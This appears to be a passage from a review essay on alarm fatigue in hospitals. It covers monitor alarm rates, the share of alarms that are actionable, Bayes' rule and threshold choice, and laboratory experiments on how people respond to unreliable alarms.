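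Alarm rates also differed greatly between hospitals. In children's intensive care, they ranged from 54 to 310 alarms per patient per day. On general wards, they ranged from 42 to 155 per monitored patient per day, and the highest rate was at the hospital that monitored the smallest share of its patients (26%). That hospital may have reserved its monitors for sicker children. When alarms are averaged over all the children on the wards, it has the second-highest rate.

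### How the definition changes the figure

Paine and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of how often alarms occur and what they mean. They found the studies too different to average, and gave a range for each setting:

| Setting | Share of alarms that were actionable |
|---|---|
| Adult intensive care | Under 1% to 26% |
| Adult wards | 20% to 36% |
| Recovery room after surgery, adults and children | 17% |
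| Children's intensive care | 3% to 13% |
| Children's ward | 1% |

The paper's discussion gives the share of alarms needing no action as 74 to 99%, but its results range from 64% to more than 99%. The 74% matches the lowest share found in adult intensive care and leaves out the adult wards, where up to 36% of alarms were actionable.

Alarms probably appear more useful on an ordinary ward than in intensive care because the studies measured different things. The 36% comes from a study of low-oxygen alarms in patients recovering from surgery. The figure of under 1% is Drew and colleagues' 12 long episodes out of 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, which is a much stricter test applied to one type of alarm. Excluding that figure, the range for adult intensive care is 3 to 26%.

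The definition can matter as much within a single study, as it did in Bonafide and colleagues' recordings. According to *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, Lawless had staff in a children's intensive care unit classify 2,176 alarms over a week. They classified 68% as false and another 26% as caused by staff handling the patient. Only 5% led to a change in treatment.

Many of the studies are also weak, often because one person decided which alarms were actionable and nobody checked the decisions. Paine and colleagues rated only four of the 24 studies as having a lower risk of bias. The three other than Drew and colleagues' study found that 20% of alarms were actionable on an adult ward, 6% in adult intensive care, and 13% and 1% in the two children's units that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, so at least four out of five alarms needed no action. The estimate has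 not become more precise since. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) still gives a range of about 72 to 99% for the older studies and up to 94% for newer reviews.

### Newer counts, and oxygen limits in a Kenyan newborn unit

Most of this evidence comes from rich countries. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (Masabo, Waswa and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,212 hours of data from 49 premature babies in a teaching hospital in Nairobi. The unit had an average capacity of 60 and about 13 nurses per shift. The monitors measured oxygen saturation and pulse, and produced 565,413 alarms, 44% of them audible. The median baby had nine audible alarms an hour.

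The oxygen saturation limits were 85% and 96%. About half of the babies' readings fell outside them, with 44.5% above the upper limit and 5.8% below the lower one. The median reading was 96%, so a typical reading was at the upper limit.

An upper alarm limit on oxygen saturation makes sense for a premature baby receiving extra oxygen, because too much can damage the eyes. For a baby breathing ordinary air, a reading of 100% is a good sign. The study protocol advised staff to turn off the upper limit for those babies, but they did not always do so. Masabo and colleagues recommend no upper limit for babies on ordinary air and a limit of 95% for the rest.

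They also recommend reducing the lower limit to 80%. At about that level, 3.4% of readings would have been too low instead of 5.8%. Far more readings (44.5%) were too high, but low oxygen tends to come in brief dips, each of which can set off a new alarm, and it caused 43% of the oxygen alarms. Turning off the upper limit for every baby could therefore have removed at most 57% of them.

The case for the lower limit is weaker because it rests only on the number of alarms. Seven of the 49 babies died, and Masabo and colleagues did not examine whether any of the low-oxygen alarms gave useful warning. Because 87% of alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, they inferred that most needed no action. But the default settings already included a 15-second delay, so a short alarm could follow a longer spell of low oxygen. Their recommendation of a 15-second delay as a remedy is also puzzling for this reason.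 The alarm total needs some caution too, since the oxygen and pulse alarms they report separately add up to only about a fifth of it.

Other recent counts are large but don't include any judgement of whether the alarms were false or needed action. *Variations in Alarm Burden, Source, and Cause Across Inpatient Units* (2024) reports 7,934,997 alarms at one American children's hospital over the whole of 2019, or 94 per patient per day. Low oxygen was the most common cause. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 alarms in two months at three Swedish emergency departments. In the two larger departments, an alarm went off every 30 seconds on average. About 85% of the alarms were technical, compared with 31% at UCSF. Most of these technical alarms went off because the monitor had lost the signal from a sensor.

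Wearable sensors have not solved the problem either. One system described in *From perception to response* (2026) sent an alert only after a vital sign had been abnormal for at least 14 minutes, which should have screened out brief disturbances. Of its 972 alerts, 90% were technical. Of the other 94, reviewers judged 33 true and 41 false, and could not decide about 20.

### Labelling alarms by computer

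People cannot judge alarms as fast as monitors produce them. The earlier labelling projects that Klopfenstein and colleagues reviewed covered an average of 4,183 alarms, and the largest, by Drew and colleagues, covered 12,671. Klopfenstein and colleagues' own database from Berlin has 13.5 million intensive care alarms. Test programs that applied their rules for identifying an intervention after an alarm processed more than 1,000 alarms a minute.

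For a low-oxygen alarm, the computer checks whether staff increased the patient's breathing support in the next 30 minutes, for example by giving more oxygen or raising the ventilator pressure. For all the alarm types covered, it also checks for relevant drug changes in the next 15 minutes. If it finds either, it labels the alarm actionable.

The method can count too many alarms as actionable, or too few. Staff often make several changes to a very ill patient's treatment in half an hour, and some of those changes will follow an alarm by coincidence. The computer also labels each alarm separately, so if ten alarms sound in the few minutes before a nurse raises a drug dose, all ten may count as actionable. The method can also miss actionable alarms, because the hospital's software had rounded nearly 60% of the drug times down to the nearest five minutes. If an alarm sounded at 10:02 and a nurse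 gave a drug at 10:04, the record might show the drug at 10:00, before the alarm, and the computer would miss the connection unless the programmers had allowed for the rounding.

Klopfenstein and colleagues have not yet published what share of alarms their rules label as actionable, or tested the labels against observers at the bedside. Until someone does that test, a figure based on millions of alarms could be less accurate than one based on a few thousand that experts reviewed one by one.

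### Missed events and harm

Alarm counts leave out emergencies that triggered no alarm. Drew and colleagues acknowledge that they could not look for missed events in general, but they are confident that the monitors missed nothing lethal, because several alarms preceded each of the 17 cardiac or respiratory arrests that month. This is reassuring, but 17 is a small number, and even monitors that missed one arrest in six would catch all 17 about 5% of the time. And with an average of 53 alarms per patient per hour, including inaudible ones, some alarm would have come shortly before almost any event, whether or not the monitor had detected it.

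*From perception to response* describes a study in which continuous monitoring found oxygen saturation below 92% in 98% of patients recovering from abdominal surgery, while routine checks by staff found it in 16%. About half the patients spent more than ten minutes below 85%. It is unclear how many of these episodes needed treatment, since studies of this kind did not consistently report what staff did about them. Some may have been harmless, and alarms for those would have needed no action.

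The counts also measure how many alarms staff are exposed to, not how staff respond. Only two of the 24 studies that Paine and colleagues reviewed compared nurses' response times with the number of alarms. At UCSF, five of the six patients with long episodes of ventricular tachycardia died. Drew and colleagues did not record how quickly anyone reached the six patients, so their data cannot show whether the thousands of false alarms that month delayed help.

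## Theory: why sensitive thresholds produce mostly false alarms

An accurate monitor can still give mostly false alarms, because the emergencies it is meant to detect are rare. In detection theory, any alarm without an emergency is a false alarm, even if the measurement was correct.

### Rare events and Bayes' rule

Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how common the event is, but PPV does. Bayes' rule gives PPV from the two of them and the event rate, which is the share of patients who will have the event:

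PPV = (sensitivity × event rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × event rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − event rate)]

The first bracket is the share of all patients who get a real alert, and the second adds the share who get a false one. In the invented hospital, cut-off A has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, and 0.5% of patients deteriorate. Real alerts therefore go to 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.3% of patients and false alerts to 0.05 × 0.995 = 5.0%. The PPV is 0.3 ÷ 5.3, or 5.7%.

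The same cut-off looks much better where deterioration is more common:

| Patients who will deteriorate | PPV of cut-off A | Alerts to examine per real event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 84 |
| 0.5% | 5.7% | 18 |
| 5% | 39% | 2.6 |
| 20% | 75% | 1.3 |

Raising sensitivity alone does little to reduce the share of alerts that are false. If cut-off A caught every deteriorating patient and still had a specificity of 95%, its PPV would rise only from 5.7% to 9.1%. At the original sensitivity, specificity would have to be 99.7% for half the alerts to be real.

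Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made this argument about warnings in cars. Engineers had built systems with high detection rates and low false alarm rates, but collisions are so rare that the probability of a collision after an alarm (the posterior probability, or PPV) can still be quite low.

Developers and users can therefore disagree about a detector without either being wrong. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) describes a hypothetical cargo scanner that detects 90% of bombs and gives a false alarm for 5% of harmless items. The developer is pleased with those figures. But if 100 of 10,100 items contain a bomb, only 90 of the scanner's 590 alarms are real, so the operator finds no bomb in 85% of alarms. The example also makes bombs unrealistically common, at one in every 101 items.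 If one item in a million contained a bomb, about one alarm in 56,000 would be real.

A bedside monitor also has far more chances to be wrong than a score that staff calculate a few times a day. A monitor that checks a patient every ten seconds makes 8,640 checks a day, so even with a specificity of 99.9% per check, it would produce about nine false readings. Some of these would be consecutive and set off a single alarm, but a ward with 20 such patients could still have well over a hundred false alarms a day.

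### Where to put the threshold

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains signal detection theory with a simplified example about glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure in the eye. Healthy eyes in the example have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes have pressures from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A threshold anywhere in that range will leave some healthy eyes above it or some diseased eyes below it.

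Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but produces more false alarms. Only a measurement with less overlap between patients with and without the condition can improve one without worsening the other. Swets and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with breast cancer screening. If doctors follow up every woman whose estimated probability of cancer is at least 5%, they might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. At a threshold of 2%, they might find 95 of every 100 cancers but wrongly flag 50 of every 100 healthy women.

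The more sensitive threshold finds 15 more of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 30 more of every 100 healthy women, but healthy women greatly outnumber women with cancer. If 1% of 10,000 women have cancer, the threshold finds 15 more cancers and wrongly flags 2,970 more healthy women, or 198 for each extra cancer.

The best threshold depends on what the two kinds of response are worth. Let C be the cost of a needless response and B the benefit of a needed one, and suppose that a patient has a probability p of deteriorating. On average, responding gains p × B and wastes (1 − p) × C. It is worthwhile if the first amount is larger than the second, which gives this rule:

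Alert when p is greater than C ÷ (C + B)

If a needed response does 50 times as much good as a needless one does harm, the hospital should send an alert whenever the probability that the patient needs a response is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. Most of the alerts will then be false, even though the threshold is right. *The threshold model revisited* describes a rule that the doctors Pauker and Kassirer proposed for when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. That rule comes from the same comparison of good and harm.

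In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues apply the comparison to the person who hears the alarm. If that person knows only that the alarm has sounded, they should respond if the PPV is above C ÷ (C + B).

The burden of a false alarm varies with the setting. A nurse in a hospital can examine a patient fairly easily after an alarm. When hospitals monitor patients at home, a false alarm may mean waking the patient or sending a paramedic, so *Hospital Is Not the Home* recommends alarms with a higher specificity there. A NEWS2 score of 5 also implies a lower probability of deterioration on a ward where few patients deteriorate, so that ward should use a higher cut-off if the burden of false alarms and the benefit of true ones are the same. NEWS2 has the same national cut-offs for wards with high and low rates of deterioration.

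The average PPV can make a low threshold look better than it is. Suppose the invented hospital replaces cut-off A with a more sensitive cut-off B, which has 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity. Alerts rise from 53 to about 153, and the number of deteriorating patients caught rises from three to four. The overall PPV falls from 5.7% to 2.6%, but the 100 extra alerts include only one real event, so their own PPV is 1%. Even if staff answer every alert, the change is worthwhile only if the benefit of one needed response outweighs the burden of about 100 needless ones.

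### Why designers set thresholds too low

The rule gives the best threshold only if whoever sets it fully accounts for the harm from both missed emergencies and false alarms. A monitor's manufacturer may face a lawsuit after a missed emergency, as Roger Mark told Kowalczyk, while the hospital's nurses spend their time on the false alarms. Suppose again that a needed response is worth 50 needless ones. A manufacturer that bears the full blame for misses but only a tenth of the burden of false alarms would serve its own interests best with a threshold of 1 in 501 (0.2%) instead of 1 in 51 (2%). If it bore none of that burden, its best threshold would be zero, and the alarm would sound constantly.

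Takáts modeled a version of this problem for banks, which must report transactions that look like money laundering, in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006). In the model, the government fines a bank for failing to report a transaction that later turns out to be criminal, but not for reporting an innocent one. The bank is never certain which is which, and the government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how strongly the bank suspected the transaction. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports everything, and the government learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing. Nurses are in a similar position to the government when a monitor beeps the same way for slight and large breaches of a limit.

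In the model, the government can solve the problem by reducing the fines or by charging banks a fee for every report, since each report makes the others less informative. Takáts also concludes that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes, because the government already investigates those crimes harder and is more likely to discover that a bank failed to report one. Alarms have no equivalent of the reporting fee unless hospitals refuse to buy monitors that alarm too often or charge manufacturers for the time those monitors waste.

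The evidence from banking is mixed. Takáts notes that American fines and reports both rose over about ten years while money-laundering prosecutions fell. That fits the model, but prosecutions can fall for many reasons. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections, using other banks as a control. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Pressure may have made these banks look harder for crime as well as report weaker suspicions. A manufacturer that fears lawsuits could likewise improve its detector, though lowering the threshold is cheaper.

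Another explanation besides blame is that designers do not always realise frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore the system, as Wickens and Colcombe (2007) point out in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. They cite Sorkin and Woods (1985), who showed that a person with an automated detector may do better than a person alone only if the detector's false alarm rate is fairly low. A designer who tests the detector by itself would not discover this.

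### When staff do not answer every alert

An alert helps a patient only if someone answers it. The number of deteriorating patients whom staff reach is therefore:

Events reached = number of events × sensitivity × share of real alerts answered

A lower threshold raises the sensitivity but may reduce the share answered. The answering rates in this comparison are assumptions, not measurements:

| Per 1,000 patients, 5 of whom will deteriorate | Cut-off A | Cut-off B |
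|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 80% |
| Specificity | 95% | 85% |
| Alerts | 53 | 153 |
| Events that trigger an alert | 3 | 4 |
| PPV | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| Share of alerts answered (assumed) | 90% | 60% |
| Alerts answered | 48 | 92 |
| Events reached | 2.7 | 2.4 |

With cut-off B, staff answer almost twice as many alerts but reach fewer of the patients who need help. They would reach the same number with either cut-off if they answered 67.5% of the alerts from cut-off B, because 4 × 0.675 = 2.7. Even then, cut-off B would be worse overall, since staff would make more than twice as many checks for the same result.

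The comparison assumes that staff are as likely to skip a real alert as a false one. Nurses who can see the patient or the vital signs may be less likely to skip the real ones. If the 40% of alerts they skipped were all false, they would reach all four patients, and cut-off B would be better at finding deterioration. The break-even rate therefore applies to the real alerts, and a hospital that measures only how many alerts staff answer could misjudge which cut-off is safer.

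*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) examines how a responder like this changes the best threshold, starting with Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy. Each response costs the villagers $60, because six of them lose an hour's work at $10 an hour. A wolf might kill three sheep worth $200 each, or $600 in total. The boy should therefore shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 60 ÷ 600, or 10%. This is the C ÷ (C + B) rule, where C is $60 and B is the $540 the villagers save, after subtracting their lost work, when the wolf is real. At that threshold, up to 90% of the boy's cries could be false, but the villagers in the fable stop coming after two or three false alarms.

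Roulston and Smith then assume that people obey a smaller share of warnings when the threshold is lower. In their simplest version, every forecast probability is equally common and the share obeyed equals the threshold, so people obey 30% of warnings if the threshold is 30%. When the cost of responding is very small compared with the possible loss, the ordinary rule puts the threshold close to zero. The best threshold in this version is about 58%, which produces fewer warnings but makes people more likely to obey them.

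The size of this effect depends on the assumptions. In a more general version of the model, in which responding costs 1% of the possible loss, the largest saving was over 50% and came from raising the threshold from 1% to about 30%. This occurred when confident forecasts were common and people were only slightly intolerant of false alarms. When confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saved less than 5%, because those people act only on near-certain warnings and would get very few of them.

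The second case may be closer to a hospital ward, where a score rarely indicates that deterioration is nearly certain. If so, raising the threshold may help patients less than the simplest version of the model implies, and a better detector may be necessary. Roulston and Smith say the relationship between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood, and they chose the shape of their curve for convenience. The same calculation applies to an AI agent's requests for approval, but researchers would have to measure the curve for those separately.

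### Distrust and overload

Staff could answer a smaller share of alerts because they distrust them or because they are overloaded. Distrust depends on the proportion of alerts that are false, while overload depends on the number of alerts and how long each takes to check. On a ward, two alerts a day that are nearly always false should cause distrust but not overload, while 200 a day that are nearly all real should do the opposite.

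Under pure overload, staff answer as many alerts as they have time for. Suppose they can answer 48 a day, which is all the alerts from cut-off A. With cut-off B they could answer only 31% of the 153 alerts, and if they chose them at random they would reach about 1.3 deteriorating patients, compared with 2.7 under cut-off A. When time is the limit, the number of patients reached is the number of checks multiplied by the PPV. The hospital should raise the threshold until staff can answer every alert, or hire more staff. If staff had time for 153 checks, they would reach all four patients with cut-off B but only three with cut-off A.

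Distrust is harder to calculate because it depends on what staff believe. A rational responder would answer every alert if the PPV were above C ÷ (C + B) and none if it were below. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) note in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that people often do something in between, such as answering about the same share of alarms as they expect to be true. Laboratory experiments can test these responses directly.

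Staff may also struggle to detect small differences in PPV from experience. A nurse who answers five alerts per shift would find a deteriorating patient about once every four shifts with cut-off A and once every eight with cut-off B. The nurse could take months to notice the difference, and alerts from both cut-offs might seem almost always wrong. If staff became much less likely to answer alerts soon after a hospital switched from cut-off A to cut-off B, overload would be a likelier cause than the lower PPV, unless someone had told them about it.

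Manzey and colleagues also distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (taking no action while it is silent). A lower threshold should make silence more trustworthy, but only slightly when events are rare. With cut-off A, 2 of the 947 patients without an alert deteriorate, compared with 1 of 847 with cut-off B. Cut-off B also produces 100 more alerts a day, which staff would certainly notice, whereas they could hardly notice the small improvement in reliability.

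Distrust and overload call for different remedies:

| Change | If distrust is the cause | If overload is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| More staff to answer the same alerts | Little effect | Helps |
| One alert in place of several about the same problem, with the same share real | Little effect | Helps |
| Telling staff how likely each alert is to be real | May help | Helps only if staff use it to decide which alerts to answer first |
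| A higher threshold | Helps | Helps |

The third remedy has some experimental support. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) found that false alarms did more damage when people received a flat recommendation to act than when they received a probability. A hospital might therefore show "4% risk of deterioration" instead of "urgent", although a busy nurse would still have to decide how to respond.

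Limiting the total number of alerts deals with overload directly. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated warnings about nine symptoms in people having cancer treatment. When each symptom could trigger an alert before 10% of treatments, at least one alert came before 35.7% of treatments. Limiting the overall rate to 10% and dividing it equally among the symptoms raised the PPV and lowered the sensitivity. Using the same 41% risk threshold for every symptom also met the limit, but the system then gave no alerts for anxiety or nausea, a gap that the overall alert rate can hide.

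Cazares proposes a second test instead of a higher threshold. In the cargo example, the 590 items that set off the first scanner go through a slower and more expensive one, which sounds 108 alarms, 88 of them real. The PPV rises from 15% to 81%, and the second scanner misses only two of the 90 bombs the first found. It does so well partly because about one in seven of the items it examines contains a bomb. But in a hospital, the second test is often a nurse checking on the patient. That spares the doctors some false alarms but leaves the nurse with all of them, unless a computer can do the second check.

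### Whether a duty to respond would solve the problem

Hospital policy requires nurses to answer alerts, so one could object that the number of false alarms should make no difference. Roulston and Smith's model supports part of this objection. If the share of warnings that people obey does not depend on the threshold, the best threshold is the one given by the ordinary cost-benefit rule, and the hospital can set it as low as that rule allows.

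A rule that nurses must answer alerts they distrust can work only if staff have enough time. At 20 minutes per check, moving from cut-off A to cut-off B would raise the work from 18 hours a day to about 51, or roughly four extra eight-hour shifts every day. If nurses take that time from other patients, the harm to those patients should be counted in C, and the best threshold is higher than it first appeared.

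Nurses must also keep examining patients carefully. With cut-off B, a nurse examines about 38 patients to find one who is deteriorating, and might start only glancing at them. The record would still show a response every time. Managers would need to know whether nurses had examined each patient properly, which is much harder to measure than whether they pressed a button or arrived within ten minutes.

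If the hospital had enough staff and they examined every patient with equal care, using cut-off B would let them find four deteriorating patients a day instead of three. Finding the extra patient would take about 33 hours of staff time, and the hospital would still have to decide whether those hours could do more good elsewhere.

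## Laboratory experiments on how people respond to unreliable alarms

The comparison of cut-offs A and B assumed what share of alerts staff would answer. Laboratory experiments can measure how that share changes as alarms become less reliable. Researchers randomly assign people to groups that receive different proportions of real and false alarms. If people who receive more false alarms respond less, researchers can attribute the difference to the false alarms, which they cannot do from incident reports or alarm counts.

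### Slower responses to unreliable warnings

In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) reported experiments in which participants faced the threat of an electric shock. In one set-up, warnings A, B and C led up to the shock, and participants had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as Warning A began. Breznitz then limited the time participants had to decide, because he thought the timing of the decision might explain how protective behaviour was related to fear.

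He distinguished the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on protective behaviour. The same distinction matters for alarm fatigue, because a nurse may no longer feel any urgency but still go to the bedside. However, his participants were protecting themselves, whereas a nurse responds to an alarm to protect a patient.

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how quickly participants reacted to warnings while working on a tracking task. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and fast reactions. Participants reacted quickly when the PPV was high and mostly slowly when it was low. According to Manzey and colleagues, responses were mostly quick at PPVs of 39% and above and shifted to slow at 25%, the lowest value tested.

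At middle-to-low PPVs, the response times fell into two clusters, one fast and one slow, so an average would have been close to few of them. The same could happen on a ward where nurses answer some alarms immediately and finish what they are doing before answering others.

Getty and colleagues concluded that the participants' strategies were close to the best possible for the rewards on offer. Responding slowly to unreliable warnings was a sensible way to divide time between the experiment's two tasks, so slow responses are not necessarily a failure of attention. On a ward, they would be sensible only if the nurse's other work was worth more than a faster response to the occasional real emergency.

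### Probability matching

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) tested alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants answered roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be real, which psychologists call probability matching. The rest answered every alarm or none.

Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are real is a poor strategy for anyone who cannot tell real alarms from false ones. Suppose that 25% of alarms are real and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A person who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time, while one who answers a random quarter of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 for real alarms answered, plus 0.75 × 0.75 for false alarms ignored).

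If missing an emergency is much worse than responding needlessly, the best strategy may be to answer every alarm. Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is still not the best strategy. With cut-off A, staff who answered every alert would reach three deteriorating patients a day, while staff who matched would answer 5.7% of the alerts and reach one such patient about every six days.

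The minority in the experiment chose the better strategy. According to Manzey and colleagues, these participants answered every alarm when 75% were real and none when 25% were real. Ignoring all the alarms can therefore be a reasoned choice, and can be the right one if misses are no worse than false alarms. In a hospital, misses are usually worse, so a nurse who reasoned the same way but gave too little weight to a missed emergency could do great harm.

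People may match because it feels right and they don't stop to think about it. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* found that people matched even with money at stake and no pattern in the outcomes to exploit. Those who matched scored lower on a test of whether people stop to question an intuitive answer. Once the researchers described the strategy of always choosing the likelier outcome, many of those who had matched agreed it was better, which suggests that a clear explanation or rule might stop some people from matching.

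Manzey and colleagues found less matching in a newer experiment, in which 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system checked containers of the product for faults. The students had five seconds to decide whether to send each container back, and meanwhile did arithmetic to order supplies. They gained two points for a correct decision about a container and lost two for a wrong one. Each student worked with an alarm system that had a PPV of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%.

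The average response rates looked like matching for PPVs of 50% or less. With a PPV of 10%, for example, students answered about 16% of the alarms in the second half of the experiment. But individual strategies differed widely. Of the 35 students with PPVs of 50% or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of the alarms, three answered nearly all of them, and 16 were in between. Most of the students in between were not matching closely either. Those with a PPV of 50%, for instance, answered an average of 66% of the alarms.

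Matching and all-or-none strategies are hard to tell apart when the PPV is 10% or 90%, because someone who matches will ignore nearly every alarm at 10% and answer nearly every alarm at 90%. In the three middle groups, half of the 34 students used an all-or-none strategy, compared with the 10% that Bliss and colleagues reported. One possible reason is that Manzey and colleagues gave their students 100 practice trials with feedback and then showed them exactly how often the alarm was right.

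This experiment also helps separate distrust from overload. Manzey and colleagues varied the PPV by changing how many containers were faulty, while keeping the alarm's sensitivity and specificity constant. Their figures imply about 42 alarms per 100 containers at a PPV of 10% and about 72 at a PPV of 90%. The students who ignored the most alarms had the fewest to answer, so the number of alarms can't explain why they ignored them.

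### What false alarms and misses each do

The distinction between compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) and reliance (trusting its silence) comes from an experiment by Meyer, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). Students in a simulated production plant judged a visual display with the help of a warning light, and Meyer varied how informative the light was. The students adjusted only partly to the light's quality and kept responding to a useless light throughout the experiment. A useless light was especially hard to ignore when it was part of the display they were judging.

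This is the reverse of the cry-wolf effect, because people paid too much attention to a bad warning. In a similar experiment, reported in *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task* (2001), participants saw a green or red cue before the numbers they had to judge. They tended to ignore low-quality cues and rely only on very good ones. How a warning appears may therefore affect whether people can disregard it.

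In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. If an alarm never misses an emergency, its silence can always be trusted, however many false alarms it gives. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this theory with 32 students. They used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 half-minute trials. The same students later featured in a 2007 journal article.

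Three groups had help from an alarm and one did not:

| Group | Real alarms | False alarms | Failures with no alarm | Average response time after a real alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect alarm | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Alarm prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 seconds |
| Alarm prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 seconds |
| No alarm | – | – | 40 | 0.91 seconds (after the failure itself) |

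Misses did not affect compliance. Students whose alarm missed four out of five failures still responded at once when it sounded, because it never gave a false alarm. Students who got false alarms were about four times slower to respond than students with a perfect alarm. They were also slower than students with no alarm, and worse at telling failures from normal readings, even though 56% of their alarms were real.

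The students who had many false alarms still paid attention to the alarms. They accepted 93% of the real ones and 35% of the false ones, so they were probably reading the gauge before they decided. An unreliable alarm could be worse than none in this experiment partly because each student had only one gauge to watch and could always see it. A nurse with several patients in different rooms cannot watch all of them this way.

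False alarms also seemed to reduce reliance. Dixon and colleagues measured errors on the joystick task before any alarm had sounded, when students could safely have ignored the gauge if they trusted the alarm. The average error was 243 with the alarm prone to false alarms, 182 with the one prone to misses, and 131 or less in the other two groups. The difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that false alarms harmed the joystick task more than misses did.

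Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations for the effect on reliance. Frequent alarms may interrupt people's concentration. False alarms are easier to notice than misses, and may lead people to distrust the whole system without considering which kind of mistake it makes. People may also look at the gauge early so they can judge the next alarm quickly.

The experiment's design makes the last explanation more plausible. The alarm prone to false alarms sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Students could therefore be almost certain that it was about to sound, so reading the gauge in advance was a reasonable way to prepare. Students who did this might still have trusted a long silence. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because the students took longer to decide, but the gauge kept moving, so an early reading could soon have been out of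 date.

An earlier eye-tracking study, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues' *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had suggested the same thing. According to Dixon and colleagues, when an alarm gave many false alarms, people flying simulated drones looked more at the instruments it monitored and less at their other tasks. The study was too small to be conclusive.

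Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms made students rely less on the alarm's silence. In the three groups where silence was correct at least 86% of the time, all the students relied on it, though the share of false alarms ranged from 50% to 90%. The students could not look at the underlying data, so they had less reason to prepare for an alarm.

False alarms can even improve people's performance on other tasks if people ignore the alarms. Wickens and Colcombe found that more false alerts about nearby aircraft made student pilots less compliant with the alerts but better at a simulated flying task. They concluded that alerting systems prone to misses are harmful and that some increase in false alarms is justified. In the chemical plant experiment, the students who got mostly false alarms also did more arithmetic. Ignoring a false alarm saves the time it would take to check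 it, so good performance on other tasks is not evidence that an alarm system is working well.

### What restores responding

Giving people a way to check an alarm had the largest effect. Manzey and colleagues repeated their experiment with 80 students, who could now open a menu and inspect the container before deciding. A check took about eight seconds and interrupted the arithmetic, but it always gave the right answer. Hardly anyone ignored the alarms. Even with a PPV of 10%, students checked nearly all of them and made the right decision 98% of the time.

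The students were more accurate with unreliable alarms than with reliable ones. With PPVs of 70% and 90%, they often accepted the alarm without checking and were right 82% and 87% of the time. They seemed willing to take a 10% risk of responding needlessly but not a 10% risk of missing a fault, though both mistakes lost them two points. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical plant story used in the experiment may have made misses seem more serious, or that people would rather be wrong by following an alarm than by ignoring it.

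This checking left less time for the arithmetic. Students whose alarms had PPVs of 50% or less completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the experiment without checks. In a third experiment, with 60 students, each check took longer, about 14 seconds, but the students checked only slightly less. Three of them ignored more than 80% of the alarms.

A fourth experiment, also with 60 students, kept the original eight-second check but added another task. With a PPV of 10%, students ignored most of the alarms, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. With a PPV of 30%, checking was still the most common response. Overload can therefore make people ignore alarms they would otherwise check, though it did so mainly when the alarms were very unreliable. A hospital that adds staff might get more responses without changing its thresholds, provided that staff have a quick way to check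 alarms.

Many nurses do not have a check like the one in the experiment. Adding the heart trace to text messages like those in Bonafide and colleagues' hospital would give them something closer to it. The trace would still leave some doubt, and Manzey and colleagues say they don't know how much certainty a check must provide to have the same effect.

Another approach is to use likelihood alarms, which have several levels that show how likely an emergency is. The evidence for them is mixed. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment from their own laboratory in which such alarms improved decisions when people had no other information. But Wickens and Colcombe found that three levels of alert were no better than two, perhaps because their student pilots could also see the traffic on a display. If that is the reason, likelihood alarms would help most where a nurse is far from the patient.

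Telling people an alarm's overall reliability may have less effect. The students in the chemical plant experiment all saw the true figures, yet nearly half of those whose alarms had PPVs of 50% or less still used a mixed strategy. Most had already estimated the figures quite accurately from practice, so they learned little from being told. Nurses might learn more, because they rarely get a hundred alarms in a row with immediate feedback on each.

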